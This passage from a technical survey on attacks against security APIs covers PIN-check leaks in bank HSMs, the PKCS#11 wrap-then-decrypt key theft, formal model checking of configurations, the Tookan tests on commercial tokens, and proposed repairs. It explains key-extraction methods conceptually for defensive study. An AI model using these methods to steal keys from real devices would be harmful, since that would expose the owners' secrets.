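### Fraud, and the card industry's response

Criminals have certainly stolen encrypted PINs and used them to get cash, but it is much less certain that they did so by exploiting leaky PIN checks.

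Steel's statement that attacks on HSM interfaces played a part in large-scale fraud rests on a Wired article, *PIN Crackers Nab Holy Grail of Bank Card Security* (Zetter, 2009). In it, Bryan Sartin, who led investigations at Verizon Business, said that thieves had taken encrypted PINs and found a way to crack them. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *Subverting PIN Encryption For Bank Cards* describes how poor configuration or unnecessary functions let a thief trick an HSM into giving up an encryption key. That is closer to the key thefts from the Visa and IBM modules than to a decimalisation table attack. Security analysts at Securosis thought the Wired article's headline and some of its contents were misleading, and wondered whether somebody was exaggerating the attackers' skill to hide mistakes in how the systems had been set up.

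The best-documented theft of the period was from RBS WorldPay, a payment processor in Atlanta. The US Department of Justice (2009) alleged that a gang broke the encryption protecting payroll cards, raised the limits on the accounts and sent out 44 counterfeit cards. Their accomplices took more than $9 million from over 2,100 cash machines, in less than 12 hours according to Dark Reading's *Estonian Bank Hacker Extradited to U.S*. Digital Transactions reports that two of the defendants allegedly worked out how to decrypt the PINs by "reverse engineering", but gives no further detail on the method. It could have been an API attack or, equally, one of several other things.

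Berkman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *The Unbearable Lightness of PIN Cracking*, suggest that flaws in PIN functions may explain some "phantom withdrawals", for which neither the customer nor the bank accepts responsibility. They give no example of this happening. The evidence shows that the threat to encrypted PINs was real, but it does not tie any known fraud to the decimalisation table.

The card industry acted anyway. The rule on unexpected command sequences in its 2009 HSM standard, which Steel quotes, also covers unknown commands, wrong parameters and commands sent in the wrong mode. It forbids the output of "other sensitive information" as well as readable PINs. The part about parameters fits the decimalisation table attack best, because the attack repeats one ordinary call and only the inputs are unusual. But the device never outputs a PIN during the attack, so the rule forbids the attack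 only if a "no" counts as sensitive information. A tester who examined each answer separately could easily decide that it does not.

### Which remedies remove the leak

The surest remedy is to stop the caller from choosing the table. Some PIN methods work only with the standard table, and for those the device can refuse any other. Banks with their own tables are harder to protect. The device could require a table to produce as many different digits as possible, which would defeat Bond and Zieliński's first two methods, but their third makes only small changes to the genuine table and would still work. They concluded that, for these banks, the device needs cryptographic proof that somebody has authorised the table. Until then, Bond told The Register in *How to get an ATM PIN in 15 guesses* (2003), banks should make sure nobody could change the table without permission.

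Centenaro and colleagues extended this protection to all the inputs. The account number, encrypted PIN, offset, table and other inputs arrive with a message authentication code, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The device runs the check only if the tag matches. An attacker can still replay a complete set of inputs recorded earlier, and the check still has to reveal whether a PIN is right. But the researchers proved, in a model of the interface, that a caller cannot learn more than that by altering the inputs.

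Such a change would be expensive to make across the world's bank networks. *Blunting Differential Attacks on PIN Processing APIs* (Focardi, Luccio and Steel, 2009) proposed a weaker integrity check that would need few changes. Focardi and Luccio say that it makes attacks 50,000 times slower but not impossible. If that means 50,000 times as many calls, an attack that took 15 PIN checks would take 750,000. Simply guessing the PIN would then be much quicker wherever an attacker could do it, so the leak would hardly be worth using.

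A limit on queries, which brokers for AI agents also use, doesn't fix the leak but is meant to stop the attacker before the answers reveal the PIN. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how many queries it allows. After q yes-or-no answers, the chance of naming the right PIN is at most 2^q in 10,000, compared with q + 1 in 10,000 for plain guessing. With three answers, that is 8 in 10,000 against 4, so the leak barely helps. With ten, it is 1,024 against 11. Even a three-query limit applies to each account separately, so a thief who could query a million accounts might still get up to 800 PINs.

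How well the limit works also depends on when its count resets. Bond and Zieliński consider an alarm that goes off after three failures in a row. The count returns to zero each time the real customer enters the correct PIN, so an attacker can spread the queries between the customer's transactions. A count that never reset would prevent this, but it would eventually lock out honest customers who sometimes mistype.

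Berkman and Ostrovsky's attacks undermine query limits. One of them uses the call that re-encrypts a PIN on its way from one bank to another. The call returns an encrypted PIN, which under the right conditions has 10,000 possible values, enough to carry all 13.3 bits at once. After 20,000 preparatory calls, which need not involve any victim's account, the attacker needs only one or two calls for each PIN, so a limit of three per account would not stop the attack. Berkman and Ostrovsky advise banks to permanently disable any call they do not need, but every bank that relays PINs needs this one. They conclude that only a change to the standard would prevent the attacks.

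Logging does not reduce the leak and may not reveal it. Banks did not necessarily keep central records of PIN checks, and Bond and Zieliński doubted that an auditor would notice 15 extra ones among millions. Berkman and Ostrovsky mention a few banks whose own software stalls whenever anything else uses the HSM, but a short delay is hard to tell from an ordinary fault. Bond and Zieliński regarded better monitoring as a stopgap. In the long run, they wanted banks to stop using decimalisation tables and store encrypted, randomly generated PINs in an online database, as some banks already did.

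## Model checking the PKCS#11 key management standard

Jolyon Clulow, who described how PIN error checks leak information, also found a flaw in PKCS#11 that an attacker can exploit with two calls. The standard's designers had portable devices such as smartcards in mind, but by 2003 vendors of larger security hardware were using it too. In *On the Security of PKCS #11*, Clulow (2003) asked whether the standard was a suitable interface for an HSM.

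### Wrap, then decrypt

Suppose a device holds a secret key, k1, that an attacker wants. Its owner has marked k1 sensitive but left it extractable, so that it can leave the device in wrapped form for backup. The device also holds a key, k2, which has both the wrap and decrypt attributes. The attacker controls a program that has logged in to the device and has handles for both keys, but not their values.

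The program first asks the device to wrap k1 under k2. The device checks that k2 may wrap keys and that k1 may leave the device in wrapped form, then returns k1 encrypted under k2. The program sends this result back as if it were ordinary encrypted data and asks the device to decrypt it with k2. The device checks that k2 may decrypt data, then returns k1 unencrypted.

Both calls have an everyday use, one for making backups and the other for reading messages. The problem is that the device cannot distinguish an encrypted key from any other encrypted data, as Busi, Focardi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Analysis of Key Management Policies*.

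Key attributes could prevent this, as the type marks did in Longley and Rigby's payment network, but PKCS#11 lets a caller set them independently. Clulow counted six that govern use: encrypt, decrypt, sign, verify, wrap and unwrap. The standard allowed a key to have conflicting attributes. A program could also change a key's attributes, either on the existing key or while copying it, although the standard let vendors refuse changes during copying.

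A vendor can build a device that refuses to let a key have both the wrap and decrypt attributes. Clulow thought this would only partly work, because a wrapped key carries no record of what it is for. Someone can export a key, import it twice, and give one copy the wrap attribute and the other decrypt. Each copy obeys the rule, but the same key can now be used for both. Clulow called this a fundamental design flaw and said fixing it would require a new format for wrapped keys, which would probably break compatibility with older systems. Researchers later proposed to OASIS that a key's attributes be wrapped with it, but according to Busi and colleagues, the standard never included this.

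### The assurance that sensitive keys stay sensitive

The assurance in the OASIS usage guide that a sensitive key "will always remain sensitive" dates back to at least December 1997. Clulow quotes it from version 2.01 of the standard, published that month.

The assurance about the attribute is literally true. k1's sensitive attribute stays set throughout the two calls and is still set when the attacker reads the key. But the attribute is meant to keep the key's value secret, and the two calls reveal that value.

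Clulow noted that this flaw affects only extractable keys, so it does not contradict the designers' claims about keys that are both sensitive and unextractable. He also described two attacks that do contradict those claims, by combining some key searching with calls that derive one key from another. Marking every key unextractable would stop wrap-then-decrypt, but it would leave the owner with no backup if the device broke.

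### Describing the device as a set of rules

Clulow had shown that PKCS#11 could fail, but vendors also needed to know which versions of it were safe. They were already restricting the interface or adding their own features, often without publishing the details. A restriction that protected one customer could disable something another needed. *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2008) therefore presents a tool that searches a particular configuration for flaws.

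They used a symbolic model, as Cortier and colleagues had for IBM's interface. The model represents keys, handles and encrypted data as expressions called terms:

```
  k1, k2          keys
  n1, n2          labels that tell handles apart
  h(n1, k1)       a handle for the key k1, with the label n1
  senc(k1, k2)    k1 encrypted under k2
```

Other terms represent public and private keys and encryption under a public key. The attacker cannot take a handle apart to get the key or make a handle from a key's value. The label lets one key have several handles. Attributes belong to the label, so wrap(n2) means that the program may use the key for wrapping when it refers to the key by the handle labelled n2.

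Each state of the model consists of S, the set of terms the attacker knows, and V, a record of the attributes set on each handle. S can only grow, but the attributes in V can be both set and unset.

Every call becomes a rule of the form

T ; L → T′ ; L′

Here T is what the attacker must already know, and L lists the settings the device checks. T′ is what the attacker learns, and L′ lists the settings the call changes. The rule applies in a state if all of T is in S and every condition in L holds in V. A rule can also introduce fresh names, which represent new keys or handles.

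The two calls in Clulow's example have these rules:

```
  Wrap:      h(x1, y1), h(x2, y2) ; wrap(x1), extract(x2)  →  senc(y2, y1)

  SDecrypt:  h(x1, y1), senc(y2, y1) ; decrypt(x1)         →  y2
```

The x's and y's can stand for any label or key. Under the first rule, an attacker with handles for two keys can get the second key encrypted under the first, provided the first handle has the wrap attribute and the second has the extract attribute. Under the second rule, an attacker with a handle for a key, and something encrypted under that key, can get the contents if the handle has the decrypt attribute. (The S stands for symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.) Neither rule depends on the sensitive attribute, which stops a program from reading a key's value directly but not from wrapping the key and decrypting the result.

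Further rules cover what the attacker can do without the device, such as decrypting something with a key whose value they already know.

The security question is whether the attacker can reach a state that matches this description:

{ h(x, y), y } ; sensitive(x)

The set F of forbidden states contains every state in which the attacker has a handle marked sensitive and also knows the value of the key it refers to. The device keeps its sensitive keys secret if no state in F is reachable.

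Here are the rules applied to the example:

```
  Start      S0 = { h(n1, k1), h(n2, k2) }
             attributes set: sensitive(n1), extract(n1),
                             wrap(n2), decrypt(n2)

  Wrap       with x1 = n2, y1 = k2, x2 = n1, y2 = k1
             conditions: wrap(n2) and extract(n1), both set
             S1 = S0 ∪ { senc(k1, k2) }

  SDecrypt   with x1 = n2, y1 = k2, y2 = k1
             condition: decrypt(n2), set
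             S2 = S1 ∪ { k1 }
```

The last state contains both h(n1, k1) and k1, and sensitive(n1) is set, so it matches the forbidden description with x = n1 and y = k1. V is the same in all three states, so someone who inspected the device's settings before and after the theft would find no difference.

### Settings that a caller can undo

Cortier and colleagues could model IBM's interface with a single growing set of what the attacker knew, because learning one thing never stopped the attacker from learning another. In PKCS#11, setting an attribute can make a later call impossible, and unsetting it can make the call possible again. The order of calls therefore matters, and a set that only grows cannot represent it.

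The repaired airlock shows what goes wrong if a model leaves this out. Its panel opens a door only if the other door is closed. Suppose both doors start closed and the model never removes a fact once it has become true. Opening the inner door adds the fact "inner door open" but leaves "inner door closed" in place, so the check on the outer door still passes. The model therefore wrongly allows both doors to be open at once.

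According to Delaune and colleagues, two earlier models of PKCS#11 treated facts about the state as permanent, so they could report attacks that no real device would allow. Youn's 2004 model used a theorem prover and included only the commands needed for wrap-then-decrypt. Tsalapati's 2007 model covered all the key management commands and rediscovered several of Clulow's attacks.

Both models could also miss attacks, which is worse. They allowed only one handle per key, and so only one set of attributes, which meant they could not represent a key imported twice for different purposes. Clulow had warned about that case. Steel and Carbone then corrected the treatment of state in Tsalapati's model, in unpublished work, but they had to limit the number of calls, and the tools slowed down rapidly as the limit rose.

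The ability to switch attributes off also matters when a vendor tries to repair the flaw. Suppose a device doesn't let a handle have wrap and decrypt set at the same time. The attack still works, because a program can wrap k1 under k2, switch off wrap on k2, and then switch on decrypt. The repair also has to prevent callers from switching either attribute off once it is set. Delaune and colleagues call attributes that can't be switched off "sticky".

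### Making the search finite

An attacker can encrypt a key, encrypt the result, and so on forever, so without some further argument the search would never end. Delaune and colleagues gave each symbol in the model a signature specifying what kinds of thing it takes and produces. Encryption takes two keys and produces a ciphertext, and a handle combines a label with a key. No symbol takes a ciphertext as input. They call terms that respect the signatures well-moded, and these terms are therefore always short.

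Real attackers can ignore the signatures, but Delaune and colleagues proved that this gains them nothing in the model. If there is an attack, there is also one that uses only well-moded terms. The proof takes any attack and replaces each item of the wrong kind with a fixed item of the right kind that the attacker already knows. If a term the attacker knows contains an item of the wrong kind, the attacker could already obtain that item separately, so the replacement loses nothing. The same rules then apply in the same order and produce the same secret.

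This limits the length of terms but not their number, because a device can keep generating keys. Delaune and colleagues therefore fixed the number of keys and handles in advance. Three symmetric keys allow only nine ciphertexts, since each key can be encrypted under any of the three, including itself. If each key has two handles, 18 yes-or-no facts describe whether the attacker knows each of the three keys, nine ciphertexts and six handles. Each handle also has six attributes that are either on or off, which adds 36 facts for a total of 54. That allows 2^54 states, or about 18 quadrillion, though calls can reach only some of them.

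A script wrote out every instance of every rule in terms of such facts, and the model checker NuSMV searched for a forbidden state. The search needed no limit on the number of calls, because there are finitely many states and an attack that returns to an earlier state can skip the calls in between.

The standard ran to 392 pages at the time, and the model covered only its core: creating, wrapping and unwrapping keys, changing their attributes, and encrypting and decrypting with them. It left out signatures, session management, random numbers and the derivation of one key from another. Delaune and colleagues based their attacker on the standard's own warning about rogue programs. They assumed that such a program could take over a user's session and send any calls in any order.

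### Ten configurations

The first four experiments used three symmetric keys: the sensitive key the attacker wanted, another key on the device, and the attacker's own key, which was not on the device. Each time NuSMV found a counterexample (a sequence of calls ending in a forbidden state), the researchers added a restriction and ran it again. Once it found none, they added public-key pairs and continued. The last two experiments returned to symmetric keys to examine a weakness in one way of using a cipher.

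| Experiment | What changed | Counterexample found? | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the standard's own restrictions | Yes | 4.5 s |
| 2 | No handle may have both wrap and decrypt | Yes | 7.6 s |
| 3 | Also, no handle may have both encrypt and unwrap | Yes | 1.9 s |
| 4 | Also, no handle may have both wrap and unwrap | No | 1 min 1 s |
| 5 | Restrictions of 4, with two public-key pairs added | Yes | 10 min 30 s |
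| 6 | Trusted keys added | Yes | 3 min 28 s |
| 7 | The trusted wrapping key also gets the protection it gives | No | 1 min 21 s |
| 8 | A public-key pair made trusted and protected in the same way | No | 1 min 21 s |
| 9 | Restrictions of 4, with double-length keys and a weak encryption mode added | Yes | 3 s |
| 10 | Also, no short key may wrap a longer one | Yes | 5 s |

In experiment 1, NuSMV rediscovered the wrap-then-decrypt attack, as expected. Experiment 2 tested Clulow's first suggested repair, and NuSMV found a previously unpublished attack. Experiment 3 blocked that attack, and NuSMV found another new one, of a general type that Clulow had discussed. The published counterexamples grew from two calls in experiment 1 to four in experiment 2 and seven in experiment 3, although the count depends partly on which attributes are set at the start. A reviewer who checked every pair of calls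 would have caught the first attack but could easily have missed the other two.

It took three forbidden pairs of attributes to get a result with no attacks, and Clulow's six attributes make 15 pairs. As Clulow had observed, it is hard to know beforehand which pairs conflict. Each forbidden pair also makes the device less useful. Künnemann (2015), in *Automated Backward Analysis of PKCS#11 v2.20*, points out that all the configurations Delaune and colleagues found safe rule out a key that can both wrap and unwrap, which an owner would naturally want for backups.

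Adding public-key pairs in experiment 5 made the device unsafe again, through another attack that Clulow had already described. As with IBM's first recommendation for the 4758, the device cannot check who chose the value of a key that arrives encrypted under a public key.

Experiments 9 and 10 relaxed the assumption of perfect encryption. The researchers modelled an encryption mode in which the device encrypts each half of a double-length key separately, so an attacker can pull the halves apart. They added rules for this and assumed that an attacker could find a single-length DES key by trying every possible key. NuSMV rediscovered one of Clulow's attacks, and after they blocked it, NuSMV found a second. The series ended without a safe configuration for devices that use this mode.

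These results partly support the claim that a program can find unsafe sequences without human help. The searches took minutes at most on a single 2008 computer, and several of the attacks they found were new to specialists. But people still had to turn the standard into rules and work out a repair after each failure.

### Trusted keys

The restrictions in experiments 2 to 4 still let a logged-in program choose which key to wrap another key with. Version 2.20 of the standard, published in June 2004, introduced a way to take that choice away. It added two attributes. One, "trusted", marks a wrapping key that the device's security officer has approved. The other, "wrap with trusted", marks a key that may leave the device only under a trusted key. When a program asks to wrap the key with label x2 under the key with label x1, the device makes one further check:

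wrap_with_trusted(x2) ⇒ trusted(x1)

Only the security officer can mark a key as trusted, and nobody can remove "wrap with trusted" once it is set. So a rogue program with an ordinary user's PIN can't mark its own wrapping key as trusted or remove the requirement. Delaune and colleagues thought the mechanism was promising as long as the security officer logged in only from a secure computer, because otherwise a rogue program could steal the officer's PIN too.

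In experiment 6, the target key was marked "wrap with trusted" and one wrapping key was marked "trusted". NuSMV still found an attack, in which the attacker first obtained the trusted key and then used it to get the target key. The security officer's approval controlled what the trusted key could do, but did not stop that key from being exported from the device encrypted under a key that nobody had approved.

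In experiment 7, the trusted key also had "wrap with trusted" set, and NuSMV found no attack. In experiment 8, one of the public-key pairs had both attributes, and NuSMV again found no attack. A device with trusted keys can thus behave as documented and still leak its most valuable key because one attribute was left unset on a different key.

Delaune and colleagues concluded from the configurations they had modelled that a secure one had to forbid all three pairs, use trusted keys, and set "wrap with trusted" on every trusted key. They said it was impossible to give specific advice for such a general-purpose interface. A longer version of the work, *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11 and Proprietary Extensions* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2010), also examined additions that the manufacturers nCipher and Eracom had designed to make up for the standard's shortcomings.

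### What "no attack found" leaves out

A counterexample translates directly into a list of calls that someone can try on a device, as researchers later did with commercial tokens. A search that finds no counterexample is harder to interpret.

In experiment 4, for example, NuSMV found no attack, but Delaune and colleagues noted that a more realistic model of decryption would have revealed one similar to the attack in experiment 5. In their model, the device can decrypt something only if somebody first encrypted it under the right key. A real device will usually decrypt any string of the right length, which is why Longley and Rigby's random strings were useful 16 years earlier.

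Other flaws fall outside the model because they depend on arithmetic. Two of Clulow's attacks exploit particular details of the ciphers, which the model cannot express because it represents encryption only as senc(k1, k2). The model also omits the calls that derive one key from another, which Clulow had used to attack even unextractable keys.

The search also tests only the properties that researchers specify. Delaune and colleagues checked whether an attacker could learn a sensitive key. Falcone and Focardi (2010), in *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11*, extended the model to cover an attacker who overwrites stored keys. A device that passes every secrecy test could still let an attacker replace a key that an honest user relies on.

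Finally, each clean result applies only to a small number of keys and handles. The largest models, in experiments 5 to 8, had 128 yes-or-no variables. Adding more handles often made the model too large for the computer's 4 gigabytes of memory. Current machines have far more memory, but each added variable doubles the number of possible states, so the extra memory alone would make room for relatively few more variables.

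### Why no program can settle every case

The number of keys would have to be fixed even with unlimited memory, because secrecy in this kind of model is undecidable if a device can generate new keys without limit. This means no program can give the right answer for every set of rules. Delaune and colleagues took the proof from earlier work on security protocols. It encodes the Post correspondence problem, which asks whether given tiles can be arranged so that the text along the top matches the text along the bottom. A program that could always decide secrecy could also solve every such puzzle, which is impossible. The encoding uses no attributes, so secrecy would still be undecidable in general if every attribute were permanent.

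Researchers had known of a similar limit for ordinary computer permissions since the 1970s. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) described a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over the thing in that column. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes a row or column. Their safety question was whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it before, just as the PKCS#11 question is whether some sequence of calls could give an attacker a given key.

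Harrison and colleagues proved the problem undecidable by using the table of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Each row of the table represented a cell of the tape, and a right represented the symbol in that cell. An ownership right linked each cell to the next, and one more right marked the machine's position and internal state. Each command carried out one step just by checking a few rights and changing a few others, and when the machine needed more tape, a command created another row. A particular right could appear in the table only if the machine reached its final state, and no program can predict that for every machine.

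The proof relies on an unlimited supply of new rows, just as the PKCS#11 proof relies on an unlimited supply of new keys. Without commands that create anything, the table has a fixed size and a program can decide the question. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is still as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, and the time required probably grows exponentially. Delaune and colleagues encountered this difficulty in practice when NuSMV ran out of memory. The 1976 model differs from the PKCS#11 model in that its commands can check only that a right is present, whereas PKCS#11 rules can also require an attribute to be absent. The older model also has no encryption.

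Harrison and colleagues also gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change. They considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and making somebody its owner takes two changes. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) found an error that several textbooks had copied from the proof for this method. The proof assumed that commands which remove rights could be ignored. But under the 1976 definition, a right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that lacked it immediately before, so removing a right can make a later leak possible. Youn and Tsalapati had similarly oversimplified PKCS#11 by treating changeable facts as permanent. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the main undecidability result still stands.

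That result doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compared it to the fact that no program can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, even though people have proved that the grammars of actual programming languages are not. A designer can likewise choose an interface whose safety can be proved.

In *Analysing PKCS#11 Key Management APIs with Unbounded Fresh Data*, Fröschle and Steel (2009) showed that one class of PKCS#11 configurations can be treated as if nobody could change a key's attributes, and that a small model with few keys then gives the right answer for any number of keys. They used this to prove that the part of Eracom's interface that manages symmetric keys protects sensitive keys however many the device creates. But they also found that an attacker who somehow learned one encryption key could obtain all the others. Künnemann later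 proved another configuration safe for unlimited keys using the Tamarin prover, which can handle a wider range of designs but may run forever.

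## Automated testing of commercial security tokens

Delaune and colleagues searched models of the PKCS#11 standard for attacks, but each maker implements the standard a little differently, so anyone who found an attack in a model still had to try it by hand on a device. In *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!*, Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues described a first tool for testing real devices, which tried known attacks on a device and prepared a model of it. They meant it for makers, and for administrators who wanted to check devices before handing them out.

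Its successor, Tookan, combined the whole process in one program. Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, ran Tookan on 17 commercial security tokens. These are smartcards or small USB devices that hold a person's keys, such as those used to log in to a network or sign documents. Somebody who extracts the keys can make a working copy of the token. Nine of the 17 were vulnerable, and the other eight had "severely restricted functionality".

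### How Tookan tests a token

Tookan first works out what a token permits by observing its behaviour. This is necessary because PKCS#11 is so broad that many tokens support only part of it, and a maker may have added restrictions to stop known attacks. The process takes some care, because a token may not do what a program requests. When a user tried to change a key attribute, the earlier tool reported whether the token had stored the new setting.

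Tookan then writes its findings in a small configuration language. According to Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan*, the language can express which functions a token supports, which attributes are always on or always off, which attributes conflict, and which combinations of attributes a key may have. Tookan uses this description to build a model of the kind Delaune and colleagues used, but for one particular product. A model checker called SATMC searches the model for a series of calls that reveals a protected key.

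If SATMC finds an attack, Tookan makes the same calls on the token. To confirm that an attack had worked, the earlier tool had the device encrypt a known piece of text under the stored key, then decrypted the result outside the device with the extracted key. If the text came back unchanged, the two keys were the same.

Because of this last step, a finding that a token is vulnerable doesn't depend on the model being right. If the model were wrong about the token, the attack would fail. A finding of no attack isn't checked this way. If Tookan missed a function in the first stage, the model would lack it, and SATMC could not find any attack that used it.

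### What Tookan found

The Ca' Foscari Security Group, the Venice university team that developed Tookan with Steel's institute in France, published results for each device on the project's website. The list grew to 18 tokens, of which 12 were USB devices and six were smartcards. It gives the first flaw that Tookan found in each:

| First flaw found | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Wrap-then-decrypt with an ordinary symmetric key | 2 |
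| Wrap-then-decrypt with a public-key pair | 1 |
| The token reveals a sensitive key on request | 6 |
| The token reveals an unextractable key on request | 1 |
| None | 8 |

Clulow had published the wrap-then-decrypt attack seven years earlier. In the public-key version, the token wraps the secret key under a public key and then decrypts the result with the matching private key.

SATMC also found a variant that had not appeared in the PKCS#11 literature, even though, as the Ca' Foscari group remarked, it is simple. Almost all the tokens let a program store a key whose value it already had. If the program can also use that key for wrapping, it can have the token wrap a sensitive key under it and then decrypt the result on an ordinary computer. A rule against keys that both wrap and decrypt would not prevent this, because the token never has to decrypt anything.

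The most common first flaw was a cruder one, in which six tokens returned the value of a sensitive key when a program asked for it. The standard requires them to return an error. Another token revealed keys marked unextractable. Some tokens also let a program switch off the sensitive or unextractable attribute, which the standard expressly forbids.

The headline figure therefore overstates how often Tookan needed to find an unsafe sequence. In seven of the ten vulnerable tokens, the first flaw was a single call that the token should have refused. These were implementation errors, which a tester with a checklist could have found without a model checker. But the table lists only the first flaw in each token, and at least five of the ten had more than one. So at least three products on sale leaked keys through calls that the standard allowed.

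According to the Ca' Foscari group, every token that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable, and the other eight avoided attack because they lacked that function. So no token in the sample both offered encrypted backups of its sensitive keys and kept those keys secret. One of the eight may not have been a fair test. Its specification listed symmetric encryption, but the researchers' copy could not generate or use symmetric keys, perhaps because of a hardware fault.

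In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, Steel (2011) later reports ten vulnerable tokens out of 18. The number of restricted tokens is the same as in the earlier count, so the extra token was vulnerable. The tokens were not chosen at random, so neither count is a good estimate of how many tokens on the market were unsafe. The counts are also weak evidence about the larger devices that banks use. In *The Tookan device API analyser*, Steel mentions "interesting results" from early tests on HSMs but gives no figures.

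### Whether extractable keys were meant to be safe

Some readers objected that wrap-then-decrypt was not an attack. One, commenting on *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), the Ca' Foscari Security Group's web page announcing the work, argued that an owner who marks a key extractable has chosen to let it leave the token under any wrapping key picked at the time. Another thought the standard's designers had never intended to protect such a key from the token's own user and should have said so.

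A reply on the same page pointed out that moving a key to another token takes a wrap followed by an unwrap, and that neither step reveals the key outside a device. Decrypting the wrapped key as if it were a message does not help move it, and under the standard nobody should be able to read a sensitive key outside the token. The reply accepted that some HSMs handle key management separately, in a safe place and with a different PIN. But this protects the keys only if the everyday PIN does not permit wrapping.

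The objectors were right that the standard lets a program make both calls. But under their reading, the sensitive attribute gives an extractable key almost no protection, because any logged-in program could bypass it. A buyer who relied on the standard's assurance about sensitive keys would not have expected that.

### How the makers responded

The ten vulnerable tokens came from seven makers. The researchers gave each maker at least five months' notice and offered to publish its reply.

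RSA, whose SecurID 800 was one of the tokens that revealed sensitive keys, gave the fullest public response. It registered the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and published an advisory two days after the paper came out. Aladdin, by then part of SafeNet, sent a two-page reply for the project's website. Bull invited Steel to a private meeting at its headquarters. Gemalto responded about one of its two vulnerable cards but not the other. Bortolozzo and colleagues describe the other manufacturers' reactions as minimal, such as asking who else was vulnerable.

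RSA's *ESA-2010-018* (2010) explains that the software supplied with the token ignored the sensitive and unextractable settings on symmetric keys. A new version of the software fixed this. The flaw did not affect the token's one-time passcodes or its public-key certificates, which many customers would have bought it for. RSA rated the severity at 1.5 out of 10.

The low rating makes sense if the person using the token is honest. RSA wrote that only "a properly authenticated user" could extract a key, and its example of misuse was someone copying a key to another device. But a rogue program with a stolen PIN also passes the token's authentication check.

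The layer where a manufacturer applies a fix also matters. The Ca' Foscari Security Group's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens* (2016) reports that rules enforced in a device's outer software may be missing from the layer below. Gutmann (2025) calls this pattern common in HSMs in *Keeping Malware from Using Security Hardware*.

### A repaired token in software

The researchers also wanted to show that a token could wrap sensitive keys safely. They started with openCryptoki, an IBM library that includes a token simulated in software, and found it vulnerable to many attacks. They named their repaired version CryptokiX. The Ca' Foscari Security Group's *CryptokiX* describes four patches that a user can switch on separately.

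The first three patches apply repairs that earlier work on the standard had suggested. They forbid conflicting attributes, make chosen attributes sticky, and wrap a key's attributes along with the key. The Ca' Foscari Security Group tried three versions of the wrap-then-decrypt attack on the simulator. Each patch stopped only one version, and the token resisted all three versions only when all three patches were on.

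*A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes* (Stanley-Oakes, 2018) points out that a token that wraps a key's attributes along with the key no longer follows the standard and can't exchange keys with tokens that do. Clulow had foreseen this drawback.

The fourth patch, called secure templates, avoids the problem by limiting what each key may do from the moment it enters the token:

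```
  Keys generated on the token        wrap and unwrap
                                     OR  encrypt and decrypt

  Keys imported by unwrapping        unwrap and encrypt
```

To steal a key by wrapping it, an attacker needs a wrapping key and some way to decrypt with that same key. Under these rules, a key that can wrap must have been generated on the token, so the attacker does not know its value, and the token will not decrypt messages with it. Exporting the wrapping key and importing it again doesn't help, because the new copy can neither wrap nor decrypt. If the attacker imports a key of known value by unwrapping it, that key cannot be used for wrapping.

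Bortolozzo and colleagues write that this was the first secure configuration in the literature to need no new cryptographic mechanisms, but it restricts what owners can do with their backups. If a token breaks and its owner restores an encryption key to a new token that follows the same rules, the restored key can encrypt new files but cannot decrypt the old ones. Similarly, when two offices share a key, the one that imported it can send messages encrypted with the key but can't read the replies.

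Tookan found no attack on secure templates, but Stanley-Oakes later found a weakness that Tookan did not check for. Imported keys can both encrypt and unwrap, so an attacker can encrypt a key of their own choosing, have the token import it, and wait for an honest user to protect data with it. The attacker can then read the data, but the configuration still passes the researchers' test because no sensitive key leaks. Stanley-Oakes proved that a tightened version is secure against this attack too.

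Stanley-Oakes also examined Caml Crush, a software filter that sits in front of a token and rejects dangerous calls. One of its rule sets copied secure templates but added a function that let some keys compute message authentication codes. A caller could export an encryption key and import it again as an authentication key, even though the rules seemed to keep the two kinds of key apart. Whether this does harm depends on the ciphers in use. The earlier analysis could not have revealed it because the model did not include the added function.

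### How much of the search was automatic

Tookan is evidence that a program can search for unsafe sequences of calls without human help. This evidence is stronger than a result in a model because the attacks worked on commercial products. The program had no general intelligence and no understanding of what a key was for. In a later version of *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan*, Steel reports selling licences to Boeing and Barclays.

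But specialists had done much of the work before the search began, by writing the rules for what each PKCS#11 call does and the language for describing how tokens differ. SATMC could combine those rules in untried orders but could not add new ones. The same later slides mention new attacks that exploit a token's error messages, which the published rules for wrapping and decrypting do not include. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs* (Biehl and Künnemann, 2024) extends the protocol verifier ProVerif to turn counterexamples from models of PKCS#11 and two other interfaces into demonstration programs, though a specialist still has to write each model.

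The researchers also told the program exactly what counted as success, and it could check a stolen key against the real one. The choice of success criterion matters because a search for leaked keys will miss an attack that leaks only data, such as Stanley-Oakes's attack on secure templates.

The researchers had the tokens in hand and knew the PINs. Tookan could make any number of calls, and failed attempts had no consequences. An attacker on a bank's network might set off an alarm after a few strange requests, and so might an AI agent.

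## Key management interfaces proved safe

None of the tokens that Tookan tested could both back up its sensitive keys and keep them secret, but a better design can do both. For several designs, researchers have proved that no sequence of the modelled calls, however long, reveals a protected key. One design replaces the interface with a smaller one. Another keeps most of PKCS#11 but ties a key's permitted uses to its wrapped form. A more recent one keeps every call and relies on a few privileged users to follow rules.

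### A smaller interface that keeps a log

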